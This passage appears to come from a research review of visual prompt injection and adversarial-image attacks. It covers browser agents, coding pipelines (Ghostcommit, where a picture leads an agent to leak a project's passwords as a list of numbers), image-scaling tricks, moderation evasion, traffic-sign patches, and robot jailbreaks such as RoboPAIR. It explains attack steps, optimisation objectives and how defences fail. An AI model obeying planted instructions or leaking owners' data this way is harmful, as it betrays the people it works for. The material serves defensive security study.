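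2. The model receives the owner's request, the actions so far, the screenshot and the list. It writes a reply, perhaps explaining that rug 21 is the best match and that it will click on it.
3. The software searches the reply for a command, keeps "click 21" and throws the explanation away.
4. The browser clicks on item 21, the page changes, and the agent starts again with a new screenshot.

Planted content enters at the first stage. A seller's photograph becomes part of the screenshot, and the seller's product name may become part of the list. The seller can't change the owner's request, but the model processes the request and the seller's content together.

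Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe the same loop mathematically:

$$y_t = M(I_t \oplus \delta,\; b,\; h_t) \qquad a_t = P(y_t) \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $M$ receives the screenshot $I_t$ containing the attacker's picture $\delta$, the owner's harmless request $b$ and the history $h_t$. It writes a reply $y_t$. The software $P$ extracts an action $a_t$ from the reply, which changes the computer's state from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$ when carried out. The attacker controls only $\delta$. An attack can therefore make the model write the reply the attacker wants and still do no harm, if the software can't find a valid command in the reply or the command doesn't work.

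### The objection that plain text would do

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for attackers to use doctored pictures. Most people who can put a picture on a web page can also put text there, and text needs no optimisation. The marginal risk from third-party pictures should therefore be measured against planted text, and a doctored picture adds no risk if planted text hijacks the same agents.

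The objection is only partly right for agents that receive nothing but screenshots. These agents never receive words hidden in the page's HTML, the code that describes it, so the attacker has to get the instruction onto the screen. That is often easy, because anyone can type a product review, and the model then receives the review as part of an image. Defenders of these agents therefore have to check images, even though an attacker who can write on the page doesn't have to doctor or optimise one.

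Some attackers control only one picture on a page, such as an advert or a seller's thumbnail. They can still write words inside it, so optimised pixels should be compared with readable words in the same space. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this on SeeAct, an open research agent. Depending on the model and the wording, plain words got SeeAct to choose the attacker's exact target in 4% to 27% of tasks. Optimised pictures did so in 70% to 97%. Han and colleagues found a similar difference when they added an instruction to the text of a listing, which worked in 5% to 10% of tasks, compared with 85% to 96% for their optimised picture.

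Those comparisons probably make text look weaker than it is, because the planted words were blunt commands. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested pop-ups that politely asked the agent to sign in again or confirm that it was human. With no defence in place, these worked about 90% of the time without any optimised pixels. A pop-up is harder to ignore than a thumbnail, so this doesn't show that polite words in a thumbnail would work as well. But it would make sense for an attacker to try better wording before spending an hour of computing on optimising an image.

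Filters that read only text can miss attacks that appear in images. In tests on agents that also read HTML, Zhang and colleagues made the pop-up's wording visible only in the screenshot, and a detector that checked the page's text raised no alarms. But the button's true destination appeared only in the HTML, so a detector given only screenshots couldn't determine where a click would lead. When Han and colleagues tried a detector of injected page text against their doctored pictures, the attack's success rate fell only from 91.9% to 86.5%.

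Optimised pixels are therefore of little use to an attacker who can write freely on a page, unless a filter catches the words. They may be useful to an attacker who can only upload a picture, if the agent runs on a model whose weights the attacker can get.

### How often planted content has worked

Cao and colleagues built 306 test cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker could place a pop-up, send a message or send an email, but knew nothing about the owner's request or the agent. The planted text openly told the agent to do something else, such as finding a file with bank details and using it to fill in a form. A person would have noticed these instructions, but the study assumes the owner has left the agent to work alone.

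The team tested eight agents. On some platforms, attacks deceived agents that control a whole computer in up to 51% of cases, and agents confined to a browser in up to 100%. Average rates were lower. About 72% of the test cases needed access to the computer itself, and in 55% the attacker wanted both to steal information and to take an unauthorised action. Three AI judges read the record of each run and voted separately on whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Agents sometimes completed only part of the task, which can still be enough to leak a file. The planted words were in the HTML as well as on the screen, so the benchmark can't show how much the attacks on browser agents depended on vision.

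The next three studies used optimised pictures, and in each the attacker had the weights of the model under attack. Dai and colleagues confined each picture to an area of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advert. They tested two agents, SeeAct with four open-weight models and OpenClaw with one, on 163 tasks using stored screenshots of real websites. OpenClaw chose the attacker's action in 98.5% of tasks. The agents had no live page to click on, so the study measured their choice of next action, not completed harm.

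Each MIRAGE picture took about an hour to make. Thirty people looked at pairs of screenshots, one doctored by MIRAGE and one by another method, and picked the one that seemed malicious. They chose the MIRAGE screenshot 22 times out of 300. This shows that the other attacks looked more suspicious, but not that people would overlook a MIRAGE picture on its own.

Liu and colleagues followed their attacks through to the end. They put a doctored picture of 700 by 500 pixels on technical web pages and gave agents harmless jobs that involved visiting the page. The picture was meant to make the agent type a damaging command, for example to copy a private login key into another folder, delete course notes or stop a service. Across five open-weight models and 600 cases, the attack steadily lost force:

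| Stage | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the attacker's command | 507 | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted it as an action | 282 | 47.0% |
| The computer changed as the attacker wanted | 122 | 20.3% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the attacker's command every time, but the computer never changed as the attacker intended. On Qwen3.5-4B, the full attack worked in 56% of cases. A study that measured only the models' replies would have ranked UI-TARS as the more dangerous of the two.

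In some successful cases the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to the job it had been given, so an owner who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong. All the harmless jobs required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, which probably made the attack easier. When the agent had copied a key, the attacker would still have had to get it off the computer.

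The picture was also sensitive to position. In a separate test, it made the model write the command in 11 of 12 cases at the position it was trained for, but in none of 96 cases at nearby positions. This matters on real websites because sellers rarely control exactly where their pictures appear.

Han and colleagues largely solved that problem. Their method, WebMirage, optimises one picture over many rearranged versions of a page, with different neighbours and labels. It also concentrates on the few words of the reply that the agent's software will keep. Success fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points on page layouts not used in the optimisation. Their target was also easier than Liu's, since the agent only had to choose the wrong item from a list instead of typing an exact command.

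The researchers tested four agent set-ups and six open-weight models on 2,250 tasks, using 13 public websites and a practice shop. On the public sites, they swapped in the doctored image only in their own browser, so no real customer saw it. On average, the agent clicked on the attacker's listing 91.9% of the time. With SeeAct, the agent clicked on it in 90.0% of tasks and went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%, so it almost never reconsidered after clicking.

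The team counted only tasks in which the agent had finished correctly and chosen a different listing without the attack. This isolates the effect of the picture, but an agent that often fails at ordinary shopping would also fail to complete some hijacked purchases.

Attack images made for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 5% to 24% of the time on unrelated ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern for jailbreak images. These attacks therefore mainly threaten people whose agents run on open-weight models, because a third party can develop the images on an exact copy of the victim's model.

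### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well against a fixed set of attacks and fail once attackers learn how it works. The AdaptiveVPI benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, tests for this. Each of its 360 pages imitates one of ten real websites and has a pop-up whose button leads to a download, a false sign-in form or a request for permission. The attacker knows how the defence works but doesn't have its weights. After each failure, an AI model uses the defence's feedback to rewrite the pop-up, and it can test up to ten versions.

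The team tested an agent that sees only screenshots and another that also reads HTML, both running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B. With ten or eleven defences, the average success rates were 91.87% and 91.99%, respectively. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission. The team checked this with server logs and the agents' recorded actions, not AI judges. All the tests used mock sites and harmless files. In a real attack, the virus would still have to run after the agent requested the download.

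Without any defence, the original pop-ups already worked 92.0% of the time on the screenshot agent and 89.3% on the agent that reads HTML, and most defences barely changed this. Adapting the pop-ups therefore mattered mainly against the few defences that had worked. One of these, SnapGuard, had held the original pop-ups to a 15.9% success rate on the agent that reads HTML, but adapted pop-ups succeeded 80.6% of the time.

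Adapted pages also worked on two other open-weight models without further changes, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. An attacker could therefore test the pages on their own agent before attacking the victim's. Words that look like an ordinary notice seem to transfer between unrelated models much better than optimised pixels.

The team also retrained one detector on the attack pages. It then stopped every attack but raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other. A malicious sign-in notice can use exactly the same words as a real one. People fall for such notices too, and the study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether an agent is easier to fool than its owner.

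| Study | What the attacker controls | Success rate | Did the agent complete the harmful action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A pop-up, message or email with readable words | Up to 51% (whole computer) or 100% (browser) | Often, though sometimes only in part |
| Dai and colleagues | One advert or seller's picture, optimised | 70% to 98.5% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | One large picture in a fixed place, optimised | 84.5% for the model's reply | In 20.3% of cases |
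| Han and colleagues | One listing's picture, optimised | 91.9% for the click | In 86.9% of tasks with SeeAct |
| Zhang and colleagues | A pop-up with readable words, and the page behind it | About 92% | Yes, on mock sites |

### Images that spread between agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated how a doctored image might spread among up to a million agents, all running the open-weight model LLaVA-1.5. In each round, the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair took an image from its memory and asked about it. The other answered and stored the image. The researchers gave one agent an image optimised so that agents would choose to share it and produce harmful questions and answers. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were infected.

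The mathematics is that of an epidemic. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the picture, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier who asks a question infects its partner, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

A carrier asks the question in only half of its chats, so at the start, when almost no agents are infected, it infects about $\beta/2$ others per round. It also has a chance $\gamma$ of recovering each round. The picture therefore spreads if $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$ and dies out otherwise. If carriers infect 80% of the partners they question, then to stop the spread, agents would need at least a 40% chance per round of discarding the picture. If every attempt worked and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

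The simulation shows that harm could grow much faster than the number of images an attacker plants, but not that this is likely among real agents. Every simulated agent ran the same model, now long out of date, and the chats required them to exchange pictures. Real agents run on various models, so one optimised picture would probably not infect them all. An office where hundreds of identical agents share documents would be closer to the simulation. The infected agents in the simulation only talked, whereas a hijacked agent today could send files or run commands.

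### Injection rates on commercial products

Attacks succeed much less often in developers' own tests than in the academic studies, at least for the newest models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports large improvements for agents that use a whole computer.

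Earlier products did worse, especially when attackers could keep trying:

| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 1, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| | 200, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| | 200, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The tests differ, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5. In a coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, so how often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the agent is doing.

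Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt on Opus 4.5, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the observed figure was 63%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. To benefit from repeated attempts, an attacker also has to see what happened. A seller who plants a picture usually can't, but could subscribe to the same product and practise there. This requires an account with the developer, which the developer could close if it noticed the practice runs.

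Safeguards outside the model account for part of the improvement. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 alone and in 1.4% after the company added its improved safeguards. Anthropic cautioned that even 1% is a meaningful risk. At 1.4%, if 10,000 such agents visited a malicious page, it would hijack about 140 of them.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Anthropic also designed the test, and real attackers will eventually try something its scenarios leave out. The headline rates don't separate planted words from doctored pictures, so the success rate for attacks through pictures alone could be higher or lower than the overall rates.

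Other developers have published less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent work and showed how they changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google gave none. A missing figure doesn't show whether a product is safe, but it prevents buyers from comparing the risks.

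The academic success rates of around 90% and Anthropic's near-zero rates can both be correct. Zhang's and Han's teams attacked small or older open-weight models, mostly without a developer's safeguards. Anthropic tested a large new model that it had trained to resist injection. Someone who runs an agent on a small downloaded model has a setup closer to those in the academic studies, so they are probably at far greater risk than a customer using Opus 5.

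### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most publicly described attacks on released AI browsers have used text. After OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, security researchers manipulated it with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said some attacks of this kind will probably persist.

Researchers have also found image attacks on real products, and Zhang and colleagues cite two from 2025. The browser company Brave showed that a rival AI browser, Comet, could pick up instructions from text in a screenshot that was too faint for a person to notice. The security firm Trail of Bits made pictures whose hidden instructions became readable only after a service had shrunk them. Both attacks used written instructions, so the attacker did not need to optimise an image against a particular model.

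These were demonstrations by people who wanted the flaws fixed, and they had no known victims. None of the five agent studies reports a real attack with an optimised picture either. Such attacks would be hard to detect, because a hijacked purchase looks like a poor choice by the agent and the owner may never complain. Still, the pattern fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishing sites, where simple tricks were often enough. Criminals have little reason to spend an hour optimising a picture while a hidden sentence still works.

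That could change if filters for planted text improve faster than filters for images. Optimised images would then become more useful to the attackers who can make them, mainly against agents that run on open-weight models.

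## Images in coding, document and screening pipelines

An automated pipeline is software that passes files to a model without a person looking at each one, whereas someone using a browser agent can watch the pages it opens. Companies use these pipelines to check code changes, read scanned invoices, sort medical images and screen uploaded pictures.

Most pipelines have some check on their inputs, such as a filter, a second model or a person who approves files in batches. The check helps only if it covers the same content that the model reads, and often it doesn't. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, shows people formatted text, which can hide parts of the underlying file. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that most agents receive the raw file, so a project's maintainer may not see text that the maintainer's agent reads.

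Pictures create a second mismatch, because many tools that check text skip them:

| Where the attacker puts the instruction | Does a person see it? | Does a text-only checking tool see it? | Does the agent see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words in a file | Yes, if they read the file | Yes | Yes |
| Text that the formatting hides | No | Yes, if it gets the raw file | Yes |
| Words in a picture | Only if they open the picture | No | Yes, if it opens the picture |
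| Words that appear when software shrinks a picture | Probably not | No | Yes, if its software shrinks the picture the right way |

Today's coding agents rely almost entirely on text, according to *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (Ma, Shi and Yan, 2026). In the paper's experiments, adding diagrams of a project's structure cut the input an agent had to process by up to 26%, with no loss of accuracy. Developers therefore have a financial reason to give agents more pictures.

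### Ghostcommit

In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit, which demonstrates how a picture can make a coding agent leak a project's passwords. The attack starts with a pull request, a proposal to change a project's shared code.

1. The attacker's pull request adds a picture and a page of house rules for coding agents. The rules look ordinary and refer the agent to the picture for a technical detail.
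2. An automated review tool reads the rules, skips the picture and finds nothing wrong. The project accepts the change.
3. Days later, a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature. The agent reads the rules, opens the picture and follows the written instructions in it. It copies the project's file of passwords and access keys into the new code, disguised as a list of numbers.
4. The developer sees that the feature works and publishes the code. The attacker downloads it and turns the numbers back into text.

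Antipov (2026) reports in *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* that in one test the agent wrote 311 numbers that exactly matched the secret file. Tools that search code for leaked passwords missed them because a list of numbers doesn't look like a password.

When the researchers gave the instruction in plain text, two review tools, CodeRabbit and Bugbot, immediately flagged it as a severe problem, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. Neither tool flagged the instruction when it was in an image, even after the researchers added the words "malicious prompt injection" to the image. The attack didn't need optimised pixels or faint lettering. CodeRabbit's default settings exclude such image files from review, as Hyrax's *Ghostcommit and HalluSquatting* (2026) explains.

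The attack using only planted text failed and the one using a picture worked, which suggests that the picture added something. But the two attacks also differed in structure. The text version was a blunt command in one place, while the picture version was split between two files. An attack split between two text files might also have fooled the tools, so that version would need to be tested to isolate the effect of the picture.

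In many projects the attacker wouldn't need a picture at all. The group looked at 6,480 recent pull requests in 300 of the most active public projects. Of those that projects accepted, 73% had received no substantive review by a person and none by a tool. Plain text would have got through just as well there. The picture adds risk in the remaining 27%, and only where the reviewer doesn't open it. (The 73% probably overstates a stranger's chances too, because maintainers may wave through changes from colleagues whom they know.)

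### The same model in different tools

Results depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that decides which files it loads, what instructions it gets and what it may do. Hyrax lists these combinations:

| Coding tool | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | Leaked the secrets |
| Antigravity | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Leaked the secrets |
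| Antigravity | Claude Opus | Wrote the secrets into the code, then deleted them |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.7 | Refused |

A later post, Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026), reports ten runs for each combination, and that Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets in every run with Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.5. Hyrax sells a code review product, so it benefits from alarming results. Ten runs is also a small sample. If the runs were independent, ten leaks out of ten would be compatible with a true leak rate as low as 74%, and ten refusals with a rate as high as 26%.

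Sonnet is the clearest comparison because it ran in all three tools. It followed the instructions in the image in two of them and refused in Claude Code on the grounds that leaking secrets was inappropriate, according to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026). This is good evidence that the harness can decide the outcome, but weaker evidence for the broader claim, repeated in several reports, that the harness matters more than the model. Claude Code ran only Anthropic models on Hyrax's list, so the list doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would have refused there.

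The refusals don't show that Claude Code is safe from planted instructions in general. Researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme hid prompts in a clean-looking GitHub project and got Claude Code to run malicious commands, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident database. In October 2026 Forever Security reported finding a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told a coding agent to install known malware. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't work out how the file got there. Similar files hijacked both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the company's own tests (David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026).

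The file in the Downloads folder was plain text and was on a real customer's computer. Ghostcommit was a demonstration, although NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists it under incidents.

Review tools can close the specific gap that Ghostcommit exploited if they open the images. The ASSET group built a reviewer that does this and tested it on 80 new pull requests. It caught 49 of 50 attacks, including every one that hid instructions in an image, and raised no false alarms on the 30 harmless requests. It ran on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory, so cost is not a good reason to skip images. But with only 30 harmless requests, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%. Even a 5% rate would produce about 320 false alarms on a set as large as the group's survey. The test also didn't give attackers a chance to adapt to the new reviewer.

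### What DeepKeep claims about InkJect

Ten days before Ghostcommit, the security company DeepKeep (2026) announced a similar attack, which it calls InkJect. An attacker puts a picture with hidden instructions in a public code project, and a developer asks a model to build something using that project. In DeepKeep's example, the developer asked for a basic information page for a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

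DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable, and says the same models would refuse the instruction as text. It also reports that slanting the words in a picture stopped text-extraction software from reading them, while the models still could. If so, a pipeline that checks the extracted text can miss an instruction that the model follows.

These claims come from DeepKeep, which sells products that address the problem. DeepKeep says only that success rates varied across the models, so an attack could work nine times in ten or one time in fifty. A list of vulnerable models is also hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used, because Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in Cursor but refused in Claude Code. DeepKeep is wrong that academics have devoted little more than one paper to this kind of attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid instructions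 in images in 2023, and several teams have done so since.

The basic claim is still plausible because Ghostcommit shows the same thing in more detail. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic about the flaw. InkJect's login system would be easier to catch than its picture, because it is ordinary code in the proposed change and a reviewer could notice it without opening the image. This kind of review works less well against Ghostcommit, where the stolen passwords look like a dull list of numbers.

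### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

A person who opens every picture can still miss an attack if the model receives a different version. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the firm stole a user's data through Google's Gemini command-line tool with a picture whose hidden words appeared only when it was shrunk.

Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who controls those pixels, 6.25% of the original, controls the whole picture the model receives, and can use the rest to make the full-size picture look like a holiday photograph to a person. Most programs blend neighbouring pixels instead, but they give some pixels more weight than others, so a careful attacker may still be able to produce different pictures at the two sizes.

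Trail of Bits reports that the attack also worked on Gemini's website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. SecurityWeek notes that someone using a command-line tool may never see the downscaled image. In an automated pipeline, nobody sees the original or the downscaled image.

To use this attack, an attacker has to know, or work out by testing, how the service shrinks pictures and to what size. If the service doesn't shrink a picture, the hidden words never appear. A service could therefore refuse oversized pictures, or run its safety check on the same shrunken version that the model receives. The second fix is more general because it removes the mismatch between the two, whatever the cause.

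### Medical images and paperwork

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann and colleagues studied hidden instructions in medical images, making 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. Some of the instructions were too small or faint for a person to notice easily. All four models were vulnerable and could give harmful answers about the images.

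A hospital that let a model sort scans without a doctor's check could miss a cancer this way. But the attacker would need access to the patient's images, and someone with that access could also paint over a tumour or swap in another patient's scan. The hidden instruction is most useful to an attacker who can put words near an image but can't convincingly alter the image itself. All four models date from 2024, so their error rates would be a poor guide to those of the models a hospital might install in late 2026.

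Document pipelines are easier to attack because the attacker often supplies the document. A dishonest contractor could send an invoice with faint text instructing the model to approve it. The contractor needs no access to the company's systems, and doesn't have to trick a person if the company pays small invoices automatically. The likely result is fraud, and a payment limit can contain the losses. The same trick in a job application or an insurance claim would cause one wrong decision, or many if others copied it.

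### Pictures that get past a screen

In evasion, an attacker alters a picture so that an automated screen gives it the wrong label. A website's moderation system might pass a forbidden photograph as harmless, for instance. The attacker doesn't want the system to obey anything. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the screen gives a picture $x$, with higher scores for pictures that look more forbidden, and let $t$ be the score at which it blocks them. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

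$$s(x+\delta) < t$$

while the picture still serves its purpose for the people who will see it. This second condition makes optimised pixels more useful than in the other attacks. A seller of illegal goods needs buyers to recognise the goods in the photograph, so the seller can't replace it with a picture of a kitten. And a classifier that produces only a score has no ability to follow a written instruction. (If the screen is a general multimodal model, an instruction in the picture might work as well, and evasion then becomes a form of prompt injection.)

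The transfer results are more relevant here than they were for jailbreaks. Jia, Qin and colleagues got recent closed models to describe altered pictures wrongly, which is what someone trying to evade a screening system wants. But they tested general models on ordinary pictures rather than moderation systems on forbidden ones, so their results only suggest that the attack would work against screening.

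Someone trying to evade screening can also crop, mirror or blur the picture, or photograph it on a display. These tricks take almost no effort, and an uploader can try them one after another until a version stays online. Optimised pixels add risk mainly where the screening already catches pictures altered in these ways, or where the picture has to stay sharp.

Defenders can make a screen stricter, but it will then block more harmless pictures from honest users. Suppose a site receives a million pictures a day, of which 100 are forbidden. The screen blocks 95 of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. Attackers then learn to alter their pictures, and the screen catches only 40 of the 100. Lowering the threshold for blocking raises that to 90 but wrongly blocks 3% of harmless pictures, so staff get about 30,000 complaints a day instead of 1,000.

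How much an attacker can manipulate an image also depends on who makes it. Someone who uploads an image controls every pixel, but a smuggler whose bag goes through an X-ray scanner controls only the bag. The smuggler would have to arrange real objects so that the scan misled the software, whatever angle the bag lay at. An attack that depends on tiny changes in pixel values is of little use there, unless the smuggler can also break into the scanner.

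An attacker who alters an image to get past a chatbot's safety classifier must also make sure the chatbot still recognizes what the image shows. If both models mistake a photograph of a weapons workbench for a harmless kitchen, the chatbot's advice will be useless to the attacker. Fooling only the classifier is harder when the two models use similar image encoders.

### Which pipelines could lead to serious misuse

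Most of these attacks end in fraud, a leaked file or a wrong decision about one person. Attacks on software pipelines are the main exception because programs depend on other programs. An attacker who steals the publishing key for one widely used code library could release a malicious update, which thousands of companies might then install automatically.

The agents in these pipelines often have the access such an attack needs. According to *GitInject* (2026), they read pull requests and comments from strangers while holding a digital key to the project, and they can run commands and post publicly. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta". In Ghostcommit, the three were the password file, the picture and the published code, and removing any one would have stopped the theft.

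A leaked password is still several steps away from a major cyberattack. In an invented example, a project accepts the attacker's change 5% of the time. An agent then obeys the picture in 40% of those projects, 20% of the resulting leaks contain working keys and become public, and 25% of those keys allow the thief to publish an update:

$$0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.001$$

The attacker gets control of one project in a thousand, so an attack on a particular target will probably fail, but an attacker who sends the same picture to 2,000 projects can expect to take over two. Whether this leads to serious misuse depends on which projects those are. Most projects have few important users, and the largest ones probably reject more of what strangers send them. Sending identical pictures also makes the attack easier to stop, because once anyone finds one copy, GitHub can search for the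 rest.

Security tools deserve particular attention because they read files that may come from attackers. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an exploit that compromises Claude Code and warns against rushing AI-based defensive tools into safety-critical infrastructure. An agent that checks software for a power company may have access to systems that an ordinary website's coding agent could not reach. A single planted file could do far more damage there than thousands of doctored invoices, whether its instruction was in an image or in plain text.

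## Robots and vehicles that act on what they see

Robots and driverless vehicles turn a model's output into movement, so a mistake can injure someone directly. People can attack these machines in three ways. An owner can jailbreak a robot, using words to make it do something harmful. A stranger can hold up a sign with an instruction on it, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. A stranger can also put up a patch, a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to make the machine see or move wrongly.

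### Stickers on a stop sign

Researchers were making physical patches years before robots used language models. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier then labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

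A sticker has to work from many distances and angles, so the team optimised the pattern over many photographs at once. In simplified form:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[J\big(f(x+T(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $M$ confines it to sticker shapes on the sign. Each $x$ is a photograph of the sign, and $T$ tilts and scales the pattern to match it. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from giving the wrong label $y^*$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over the photographs. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller changes to the sign.

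Eykholt's team had built the classifier it attacked and had its weights, and the classifier only had to label a cropped picture of a sign. A car must first find the sign in a street scene, using a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon made the objection in its title, and Eykholt's team then extended its method to one detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign recognition.

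*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that many commercial systems also keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, a feature that those early tests left out. To hide a stop sign, an attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 84.8% chance at each, it hides the sign on only 19% of approaches. The true figure would be higher because neighbouring video frames look alike. The same memory could make it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection might be enough.

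### Owners who talk a robot into harm

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested whether users can get robots to do things their language models would refuse. Their method, RoboPAIR, uses one language model to write a request and another to score the robot's answer. A third checks that any code in the answer uses commands the robot has. The first model then revises the request, for up to ten rounds.

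The team tried seven harmful tasks, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, five times each on two of the machines. The third, a self-driving model, got seven driving tasks. The table shows how many of the 35 attempts succeeded:

| Machine | Direct request | Repeated with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | 1 | 32 | 35 |
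| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | 3 | 34 | 35 |

Dolphins, a driving model, only wrote plans, but the Go2 robot dog carried out the movements. All the attacks used words alone, so a doctored image could have added almost nothing.

Refusals protect little here because a harmful act often consists of harmless movements. For the Go2 robot, "delivering a bomb" meant walking forward one metre and sitting down. The robot usually refused when the user mentioned a bomb, but complied when the user asked only for the movements. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) says that jailbreaks like RoboPAIR need a lot of computation and significant access to the model. Those requirements limit RoboPAIR, but leaving the bomb out of the request took almost no effort.

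An owner who wants to do harm usually has simpler options than a jailbreak. They can steer the robot by remote control, write their own program for it, or drive a car into someone themselves. Robey and colleagues note that people have already fitted Go2 robots with guns and flamethrowers, which doesn't depend on the language model.

A jailbreak matters more when the person speaking has no other way to control the robot. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference in which someone talked a Unitree Go2 robot dog into attacking a person. If a robot takes spoken orders from anyone nearby, a passer-by could talk it into attacking its owner.

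### Written signs in front of a camera

Most strangers can't speak or type to a delivery drone or a driverless car, but they can show it a sign. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that would change such a machine's decisions. They assumed that the attacker knows the machine's task and standing instructions and can practise attacks on the same model, but can't tamper with the machine or its software.

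Their method first collects wordings that might produce the command the attacker wants. It then varies the colours and other features of the sign, and keeps whatever works across a whole set of pictures. The team tested the finished signs on pictures that the search hadn't used, adding them digitally to simulated scenes and to real street photographs. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the attacker's choice:

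| Wrong decision | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5 8B, no sign | InternVL2.5 8B, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone lands on a crowded roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| A drone takes an ordinary car for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| A car gives the wrong driving command | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL, a small open-weight model, often made the wrong choice even when there was no sign, so its 51% result in the driving test reflects a rise of only 18 percentage points.

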